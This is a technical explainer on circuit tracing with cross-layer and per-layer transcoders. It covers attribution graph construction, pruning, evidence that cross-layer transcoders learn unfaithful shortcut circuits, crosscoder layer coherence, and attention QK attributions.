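
Substituting the transcoder's prediction for every MLP output produces a replacement model. The attention layers run as usual, but errors in earlier predictions change the input to later layers, so the errors can compound. Ameisen and colleagues tested this model on prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial continuations. With their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), of 10 million features, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

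That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so they build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt:

- At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one as a constant error term.
- They fix the attention weights at their values from the original run.
- They also fix the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream.

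The corrected version reproduces the original activations and output exactly because it is constructed to do so. The match is therefore not evidence that the features work as the original network does. Even a CLT that had learned nothing would match exactly, because the error terms would supply every MLP output.

The attribution graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. A feature has a separate node at each token position where it is active, so the graph keeps positions apart even when it merges layers. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

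A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}, with w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. J is a Jacobian that treats the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation as constants. It adds up all the routes by which a vector can get from s to t, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads that move it to another token position.

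With these parts fixed, everything between two features is linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up to the input to its JumpReLU. For a PLT, the sum over ℓ has only one term, because each feature has one decoder vector. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this simpler version to Gemma-3-4B, which processes images and text.

A CLT edge can hide differences between layers, just as a position-free edge can hide differences between tokens. Suppose a layer-1 feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6 per unit of activation to a feature at layer 4. These sum to a weight w of 0.2, so the edge is 0.4. The graph shows a weak connection, although the layer-3 contribution alone is −1.2.

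### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to 1. Writing the results as a matrix A, they compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influence of each node on each other node, A² contains the influence along paths of two edges, and so on, so B contains the influence along all paths. The researchers keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then keep the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

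The number of nodes kept depends on the cut-off researchers choose. On one prompt asking for an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Because the method ignores signs, it ranks two strong paths highly even if they cancel each other out. This is useful for showing competing mechanisms, but researchers can't tell from a node's influence score whether removing the node would change the answer.

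Researchers then usually merge more nodes by hand. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three into one "supernode". They tried to automate this grouping with clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Their simplified diagrams therefore combine the merging that the CLT learned with merging based on human judgement.

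### Comparing the two kinds of transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs on the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each case. They give these figures next to example graphs:

| Measure | CLT | PLT | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One prompt completed with "telephone" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same "telephone" prompt |

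The path length is the average length of the routes from the input tokens to the output in a graph, weighted by influence. The figures in the table are not averages over many prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues also plotted curves of averages over 260 prompts. On those averages, CLTs again produced shorter paths, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the replacement and completeness scores more than any other change to the method.

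The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features. Influence that starts at an error term doesn't count. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones.

This difference largely explains why the two kinds of transcoder have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 of the influence remains traceable over 2.3 steps. With 78% and 3.7 steps, about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 remains. These results are close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths are from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but longer chains pass through more error terms. A CLT can therefore get a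 much better replacement score without explaining any single step much better.

A shorter path helps only if the steps it removes were redundant. If the original model needed them, the CLT gets a better score by leaving out part of the computation.

Comparing a CLT and a PLT with equal numbers of features also favours the CLT, because it has extra decoders. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Scores also depend on the model and the prompts, so these aren't directly comparable with the scores for the "telephone" graph.

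### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", to show both the benefit and the danger of merging. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph merges them all into features at layer 1.

They see two advantages in the CLT. It removes the duplicates automatically, so nobody has to find and group them afterwards. It also makes the graph less fragile. If a PLT lacks a feature for one link of the chain, the path breaks there and a researcher cannot trace it further back. A single CLT feature avoids this problem because it has no intermediate links.

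However, the PLT graph also shows that some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The network has no loops, so this has to happen from layer to layer. A Copenhagen feature strengthens a Denmark feature in a later layer, which then strengthens a Copenhagen feature in a layer after that. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Its layer-1 Copenhagen features supply the later Copenhagen signal directly, with no contribution from Denmark features.

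If a researcher suppresses the Denmark signal in the middle layers, the later Copenhagen signal should weaken according to the PLT graph but stay the same according to the CLT graph.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a different causal structure from the original model, which raises the risk that its mechanisms also differ. They call the CLT mechanistically unfaithful in the Copenhagen case to the extent that the reinforcement also happens in the original model. That condition matters because a per-layer transcoder (PLT) is also a trained approximation, so its graph could contain a pattern that the model lacks. In their perturbation tests, described in a later section, CLTs and PLTs matched the direction of effects in the original model about equally well.

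Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that a merged graph would probably give a causal description that differs from the underlying model. The interpretability company Goodfire later replicated the method and confirmed that CLTs can find interesting structure. But Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also mentions hints that sparse models of this kind may differ in how they break down a mechanism.

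### Crosscoders and the layers behind a feature

CLTs belong to a wider family of methods, crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced. A standard crosscoder reads the activations x_ℓ of all the layers under study at once, combines them into a single set of features f, and uses those features to reconstruct every layer:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ + b)

x̂_ℓ = W_dec,ℓ f + b_ℓ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b and b_ℓ are constants. The standard crosscoder doesn't follow the order of computation, because a feature can use information from late layers to reconstruct early ones. A CLT's features read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones, so they follow that order.

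Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large training budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. Many of its features had long decoder vectors at most or all layers, but these vectors often changed direction from layer to layer, which suggests that the network does more than pass the features along unchanged.

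Long decoder vectors at many layers make a feature look as though it belongs to all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, checked how many layers actually determine whether a feature is active. They set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero, measured the relative change in the feature's activation, and repeated this for each layer. If S_ℓ is the average change for layer ℓ, the feature's functional coherence is

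c = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

With eight layers, c ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. If removing one layer changes the activation by 100% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, c is 1.7. For a standard crosscoder on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, c averaged about 2. The equivalent score based on the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7.

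Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span layers. The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest, because decoder vectors show where a feature writes, while functional coherence measures where it reads. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream share much of their content, so a crosscoder may be able to detect a persistent feature from one layer even if the feature is present in all eight. A CLT feature reads from one layer by design, so its functional coherence would always be 1. Still, the finding shows that long decoder vectors at eight layers are not evidence that those layers jointly compute a feature.

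To get features that depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. They built the encoder and decoder weights for all layers from a shared set of smaller components, so that a feature's weights at different layers are no longer independent. They also hid each layer's input with 5% probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer. A feature that reads from only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that read from several.

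On the Pythia model, sharing the components left functional coherence at about 2, and adding the random masking doubled it. This is expected because the score measures what happens when a layer is missing, and the masking trains the crosscoder to work without one. What the features represent is better evidence. In a modified crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9, while one for digits scored 1.0. Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether features represented a meaningful concept. The number judged meaningful rose from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma-2-2B, though they caution that GPT-4o-mini isn't always reliable at such judgements.

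They also tested how well the single best feature for a category could classify texts, such as news articles by topic. On the Pythia model, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.4 for the standard crosscoder and 65.0 for separate sparse autoencoders. The modified crosscoder scored 68.1 with masking and 74.3 without it. The version without masking classified texts best, but its features still depended on only about two layers.

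## When merging layers hides intermediate steps

A cross-layer transcoder that merges a chain of features into one can drop a step that the network needs and still reproduce the output of every layer, so the resulting diagram lacks mechanistic faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains the concern with sorting algorithms, which can all put a list in order by quite different steps. Because a transcoder models a computation, it can have readable features and low error and still get the right output by a mechanism that the network doesn't have. The two mechanisms may then give different results on unfamiliar inputs. A sparse autoencoder only describes what a layer's activations contain, so a poor set of features makes the computation hard to follow but doesn't give a false account of it.

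Olah thinks a transcoder can stray only so far from the network's own computation, because it has to match the network's state after every layer. If one sorting program had to match another's memory after every step, the two would probably be the same program. This limit is weaker for CLTs. They also have to match every layer's output, but a feature that reads at layer 0 can supply the output of layer 20 without using anything the network computed in between.

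### A network with a known intermediate step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that they would know its algorithm exactly. They posted the work online in February 2026, and it later became a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 has four neurons and layer 1 has one:

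e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, e is 1 because a is true and b is false, and h is 1 because d is true and c is false. The other two layer-0 neurons are 0. The layer-1 neuron receives 1 + 1 − 1, so i is 1 and the expression is true. Changing d to −1 switches h off, which lowers the sum to 0, so i becomes 0.

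The four inputs, the four intermediate values and the result each have their own direction in the residual stream, so an experimenter can remove any one of them without disturbing the rest.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, along with PLTs for comparison. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 followed the network's method. Its features took only e, f, g and h as input and became active only when the expression was true. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features at layer 1 and produced the layer-1 output from eight features at layer 0. Four of these corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled contributions that would otherwise have made the output wrong.

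A simplified version of this lookup table shows why it works. Consider a detector for the input combination above:

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

On that input, the four terms add up to 4 and the detector outputs 1. Flipping any one input lowers the total by 2, so the detector outputs 0. Four such detectors, one for each combination that makes the expression true, give the correct i for all 16 inputs without first computing an XOR.

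A diagram of the CLT therefore correctly shows arrows from the inputs to e, f, g and h, but it also wrongly shows arrows from the inputs straight to i and omits those from e, f, g and h to i. In the real network, i depends entirely on the layer-1 neuron. If an experimenter blocks e, f, g and h from reaching that neuron, it computes ReLU(−1), so i is 0 for every input. According to the CLT diagram, i should stay the same. An accuracy score would understate the damage, because the expression is false for 12 of the 16 inputs, so a network stuck at 0 would still be right 75% of the time.

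Nothing in the design of PLTs prevents this shortcut. The original inputs are still in the residual stream at layer 1, so the trained PLT's features could have read them there instead of the intermediate values, but they didn't.

One commenter on the post doubted that the missing step matters, since a single layer can solve this task. Lange and colleagues replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original network solved the task, which it did in two steps, rather than to achieve perfect reconstruction.

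Another commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing an input with values other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table fails this test. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and then i = 1, while all four detectors output 0. The network's answer is logically wrong, since c and d are equal, but a faithful copy would reproduce the error. The trained CLT has different weights, so it might fail on other inputs instead.

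Lange and colleagues liked the suggestion but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct output on new inputs. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for any two whole numbers, though the steps differ. To tell such methods apart, an experimenter has to change an intermediate value and see how that affects the output.

### Why training favours the shortcut

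The training objective for a CLT has no term for intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues argue that it favours shortcuts, because an already active feature can write to more layers with little extra penalty.

The sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's joined decoder vector. With a decoder of length 1 for each of N layers, that length is

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

Penalizing each decoder separately would give N, which for nine layers is 9 instead of 3. The ninth decoder adds only √9 − √8, or about 0.17, whereas a new feature at the ninth layer would add 1, and the tanh in the penalty reduces the extra decoder's contribution further. Some CLTs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, so additional decoders are not penalized at all.

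Lange and colleagues consider the objection that a shallow network usually needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. Extending their example shows how large the difference can be. A two-layer network of the same design can compute the AND of n XORs with 2n + 1 neurons, while a lookup table with one detector for each combination that makes the expression true needs 2ⁿ. For ten XORs, that is 21 neurons and 1,024 detectors. However, the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, and when the expression is true, the two-step solution has eleven and the table has one. The penalty therefore favours the table as long as the CLT has enough features to hold it, which for twenty XORs would be about a million.

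The example has only 16 inputs, and Lange and colleagues accept that it may not be representative. Language models receive far more varied inputs, so lookup tables may often be too large for a CLT, which would then have to represent the intermediate steps.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If the incentive matters in practice, CLT features should be unusually active in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer, aiming for an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number at every layer. The researchers had trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so the difference doesn't come from training each layer separately.

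The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all layers. The middle layers received the most, with a peak of 14.4 active features at layer 16, and the last layer received only 0.9. A CLT trained with a penalty instead of a fixed total peaked at the same layer. For most of the network, layers that are harder to reconstruct tend to receive more features. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features in each layer has a correlation of 0.85 with that layer's reconstruction error in a CLT that has ten active features in every layer.

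The first few layers are an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its output is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues, citing Lange and colleagues, attribute this to features being penalised little for writing to later layers. Their scoring rule may also contribute, because it multiplies a feature's activation by the length of its joined decoder vector. A feature that writes equally to nine layers therefore scores three times as high as one that writes to a single layer. The result supports the claim that CLTs favour early features, but it also shows that uneven activity can simply reflect how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

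Lange and colleagues also looked at which layers contribute to the model's answer. They used existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and built attribution graphs for a mix of memorised text, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. They report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the caption of the results. For each layer n, they calculated the share of positive contributions to the top output token that comes from features in layers 0 to n:

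C(n) = Σ_{ℓ≤n} Σ_{k∈E_ℓ} w_k / Σ_ℓ Σ_{k∈E_ℓ} w_k

E_ℓ is the set of positive edges from features at layer ℓ, and w_k is the weight of edge k. With PLTs, C(n) rises roughly linearly, so all layers contribute similar amounts. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution comes from layers 0 and 1.

A CLT without any shortcuts could also produce this striking difference. If a concept appears at layer 1 and the next twenty layers keep rewriting it, a CLT should attribute all of those contributions to layer 1. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same as one that skips layers 1 to 9. The CLT and the PLTs also came from separate projects, so other differences in training could have contributed.

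Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoder features from two open CLTs, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Llama-3.2-1B, with each model's own neurons. For each feature, they measured how closely its encoder vector lines up with any neuron at the layer it reads, and what share of its decoder's squared length goes to later layers. Features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

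Shabalin and Piotrowski read this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. A more favourable explanation is that neurons in several layers may compute a feature together, which is the case CLTs are meant for, so the feature wouldn't closely match any one of those neurons.

### The MIT licence

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead researchers to different theories of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a widely used software licence, and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recalls the text or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

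In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features combine to give "sell" a probability of nearly 100%. One group promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "sale". It receives input from features that recognise the "and/or" construction and the software-licence context, and directly from words specific to this licence. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form. This suggests that the model uses its ordinary grammar and that memorisation adds a correction to it.

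The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that is active at the commas in this list. Both get most of their input from features at layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found nothing in the CLT graph that corresponds to the present-tense group. Going by this graph, the model has memorised the sentence and makes little use of grammar.

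The present-tense features were tested on 40 prompts written by a language model, 20 with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without, to check that they were more than a by-product of the MIT licence. They became active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Pushing the features in the negative direction made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". On a made-up licence, the same change produced words such as "publishing" and "printing". The features therefore also appear outside the MIT licence. If they appeared only there, a CLT could reasonably fold them into a memorisation feature.

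The steering result is weaker evidence for a skipped step than it may seem, because the two features are at layers 22 and 25 of a model whose last layer is layer 25. A feature that close to the output can change the verb form almost directly, so its effect doesn't tell us much about how the model arrived at "sell". The features also missed 9 of the 20 verb lists.

One commenter thought this CLT might simply have missed one middle-layer feature. Lange and colleagues replied that they expect the sparsity penalty to cause such misses, and that they were working on more cases. A single example can't show how often this happens. They also admit that, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma-2-2B, the CLT could be right about the licence, and the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the PLTs.

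### Cutting the handoff between layers

Lange and colleagues propose a test that can distinguish parallel layers from successive steps without relying on either transcoder. Ignoring attention and normalisation, the second of two MLP layers normally computes m₂(x + m₁(x)), where x is the stream vector. The experimenter makes it compute m₂(x) instead, but still adds m₁(x) to the stream for everything else to read. The behaviour should survive this change if the two layers work in parallel, but break if m₂ needs the result of m₁.

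To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, the experiment has to cut only the connection between them, as path patching does. Removing either layer altogether isn't enough, because both are also necessary when each contributes half of a feature. Cutting only the connection is easy in the toy network because e, f, g and h each have their own direction. In a language model, the experimenter first has to decide which part of m₁'s output carries the signal, and removing too much could damage m₂ for unrelated reasons.

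In the PLT graph for the MIT licence case, the features promoting "sell" appear to depend on middle-layer features for the "and/or" construction and the licence context. If they do, blocking those signals from reaching the later layers should weaken "sell". In the CLT graph, the feature for "sell" takes its input mostly from layers 0 and 1, so if that graph is right, the same intervention should have little effect.

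Even when the behaviour breaks, the later layer may have either turned the signal into something new or amplified the same signal. Lange and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by comparing the directions in which the layers write. If m₁'s direction is largely orthogonal to m₂'s, m₁ has produced a separate intermediate feature. In the toy network, e and h are orthogonal to i, so merging loses a step. If both layers write "Copenhagen" in the same direction, one node may be a fair summary.

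A test can also mislead when the behaviour survives an intervention, because backup components like those for the name mover heads could hide a real dependence between MLP layers.

### How per-layer transcoders can invent steps

PLTs can misrepresent a single layer even without any merging. Olah demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of every entry of a vector x. Two ReLU neurons per entry are enough:

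y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most entries of the training vectors can be zero, with the others drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds the correct features without difficulty. Olah then repeated one vector in the data. This vector, p, has a 1 in each of its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

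p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants. The feature becomes active on p and outputs p. The transcoder had also rotated its features for the three separate entries so that they were no longer active on p.

On p, the correct solution needs three active features, one for each nonzero entry, while the new memorising feature is enough by itself. Whether the memorising feature appears depends on the product of how often p is repeated and how strongly training rewards sparsity. The original layer treats p like any other vector, so a diagram containing this feature would show memorisation that doesn't happen in that layer.

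The memorising feature's output is correct on p itself but becomes wrong when the input changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, lowering the first entry of p from 1 to 0.9 lowers all three entries of the feature's output to 0.9, whereas in the original layer only the first entry changes. The original layer's Jacobian is diagonal, while the memorising feature's has nonzero off-diagonal entries because each output entry depends on all three input entries.

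Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two matrices. Computing both matrices in full would take a lot of compute, so he estimated it by multiplying each matrix by random vectors and comparing the results. The memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three entries remained slightly rotated.

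Jacobian matching also has weaknesses. Features that have large weights but are barely active can distort the comparison, because they change a transcoder's derivatives a lot and its output very little. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small effects that a clean diagram should leave out. Olah presents all of this as very preliminary, comparable to a colleague sharing early results at a lab meeting.

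Larger PLTs match real Jacobians poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the PLT's Jacobian and the real one, a measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. A score of 1 means the two matrices are the same apart from their overall size. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, the PLT scored about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from features that closely match a single neuron, and the other features scored only about 0.05 on their own.

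Many of these features also depend on the random starting point of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their starting point. Each had about 256,000 features, but only around 20,400 had a close match in the other transcoder, and more than half of those corresponded to a single neuron. A feature that appears in one training run but not the next is a doubtful candidate for a step in the network. But some features that don't correspond to a single neuron may be real. For the word "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that combine two to four neurons, each of which also responds to other things.

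Even when the true features are known, a transcoder's accurate output is only a rough guide to how well it has recovered them. In one such test, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that a transcoder with a normalised error of just 0.01 had output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones. This was clearly better than the 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. The paper's explanation is that a transcoder can't use convenient but unfaithful features because it must reproduce the layer's behaviour across all its inputs, but Olah's repeated vector is a counterexample.

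### Attempts to keep the missing steps

Lange and colleagues think the most promising change to CLTs is to penalize each decoder separately. They hadn't tried this when they published the post, but a commenter had experimented with it briefly while training CLTs for Qwen 3. The commenter reported that summing the decoder norms across layers made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers. The norms also varied more, which made it harder to set the constant inside the tanh.

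That last detail may explain the disappointing result. If the separate lengths are added inside the tanh, the total penalty still cannot exceed 1. For the feature with nine decoders, when the constant times the activation equals 1, the penalty would rise only from tanh(3) = 0.995 to tanh(9), which is almost exactly 1. Applying the tanh to each decoder before adding would give 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9, the same as for nine separate features. The informal trial may therefore have left most of the incentive in place.

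Another proposal is to discourage large differences in activity between layers. Zhuo and colleagues trained a strict version of this as a baseline, a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer. Its unexplained variance was 27.6%, compared with 27.1% when the features could go to any layer. Its average replacement score over 100 prompts was 0.577 instead of 0.617, and its completeness score was 0.894 instead of 0.902. These losses are small enough to make equal budgets practical. Equal budgets rule out an empty layer like the one in the toy network, but they don't force the features in that layer to represent the missing step, and Zhuo and colleagues didn't test whether they do. Lange and colleagues also warn that equal budgets might force spurious features into a layer that does very little.

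A CLT could also let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent jumps over many intermediate steps, but it would still allow short ones like the shortcut in the toy network, which spans only two layers.

Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of the model's own neurons. In related work on PLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature's encoder at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron (cosine similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. A CLT trained this way might still give each of those features decoders for twenty later layers.

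Jacobian matching is difficult to extend to CLTs. Comparing each layer's Jacobian separately would catch the shortcut in the toy network, because i responds to e and h in the real layer 1, while the CLT has no active features there. It would also penalise legitimate merging, because when two layers compute a feature in parallel, the second layer responds to its own input, whereas a merged feature reads only the first layer's input. Comparing derivatives from the network's input to its final output would avoid that problem but miss the shortcut. For the input combination traced above, the derivatives of i with respect to a, b, c and d are 1, −1, −1 and 1 in both the real network and the CLT, where a single detector replaces the two steps.

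## What a graph of a single prompt leaves out

An attribution graph covers one prompt and keeps token positions separate, so it doesn't average over prompts or positions. However, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed when they build one, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it.

A graph can trace the value vectors that an attention head moves, but not the comparison of queries and keys that sets the attention weights. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show.

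The perturbation tests for these graphs also keep the attention weights at their original values, so a graph can pass the tests even if the important part of the computation happens in attention.

The same problem occurs with image models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images by removing noise in steps, and also treats attention weights as constants.

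### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, edges run directly from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph is correct, but it shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because the name occurred earlier.

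Induction heads attend to "Sally" because the token before it, "Aunt", matches the current token. The direct edges don't show this match, so they omit the more interesting part of the computation, how the model picked out "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression because earlier methods could explain the match in very small attention-only transformers.

The gap is more serious when nobody can guess the missing mechanism. In another example, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". According to the graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and partly from the "B" token itself. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

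Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They guessed that the final position attends to "1945" because a "correct answer" feature is active there, and then picks up the letter "B", which an earlier head copied there. They couldn't test this with the graph, and they note other mechanisms are possible.

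### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing comparison. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a query position q and a key position k is

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each vector as a sum of features plus a remainder:

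x_q = Σ_i a_i u_i + r_q and x_k = Σ_j b_j v_j + r_k

Here a_i and b_j are feature activations, u_i and v_j are the features' directions, and each r contains a constant bias and the reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms involving r_q or r_k

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features, one at each position. If the query-side feature has an activation of 2, the key-side feature has 3, and the head's weight for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions and list them by size. The query and key edges in position-aware patching measure the effect of a whole vector, whereas QK attributions show which features inside the two vectors interact.

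The number of feature pairs in an attention score grows with the square of the number of active features at each position. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 pairs. In a 15-token prompt, each head computes 120 scores, one for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a full account of the prompt's attention scores would contain about 173 million pairs.

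QK attributions also explain the score rather than the attention weight. Because of the softmax, the weight depends on the scores at other positions too. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 if the only other score is 0, but 0.12 if the other score is 4. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", a researcher may need to know why it didn't attend to other tokens. The method computes contributions for those tokens too, including negative ones, but the researcher has to inspect them by hand. Many models also encode position by varying the query and key matrices with the distance between tokens, which affects the score without appearing in the residual stream.

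### Which heads carried an edge

A researcher also needs to know which of a model's many heads to examine. An edge in a transcoder graph can combine many routes, because the signal can pass through several heads between one feature and the next. In GPT-2 small, it can go through any one of twelve heads at each layer or bypass them all. Two features six attention layers apart therefore have 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, possible routes between them, without counting the different token positions the signal could pass through.

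Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using features from sparse autoencoders at every layer of the residual stream. Each edge then joins neighbouring layers and can pass through only one head at a time. The part of an edge that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(p_s, p_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, V_h and O_h are the value and output matrices of head h, and A_h is that head's attention weight between the features' positions. Each term is one head's share of the edge, which the researchers call its head loading.

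With this choice, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the edges may hold only for the exact prompt. It also brings back the long chains of repeated features that cross-layer transcoders merge. Kamath and colleagues tried two other designs that kept transcoders for the MLP layers or replaced the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

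### What the feature pairs revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Two kinds of interaction make these heads attend to "Sally", one that favours any name and one that favours names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from only the key side of the 3–10% of heads with high loadings, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

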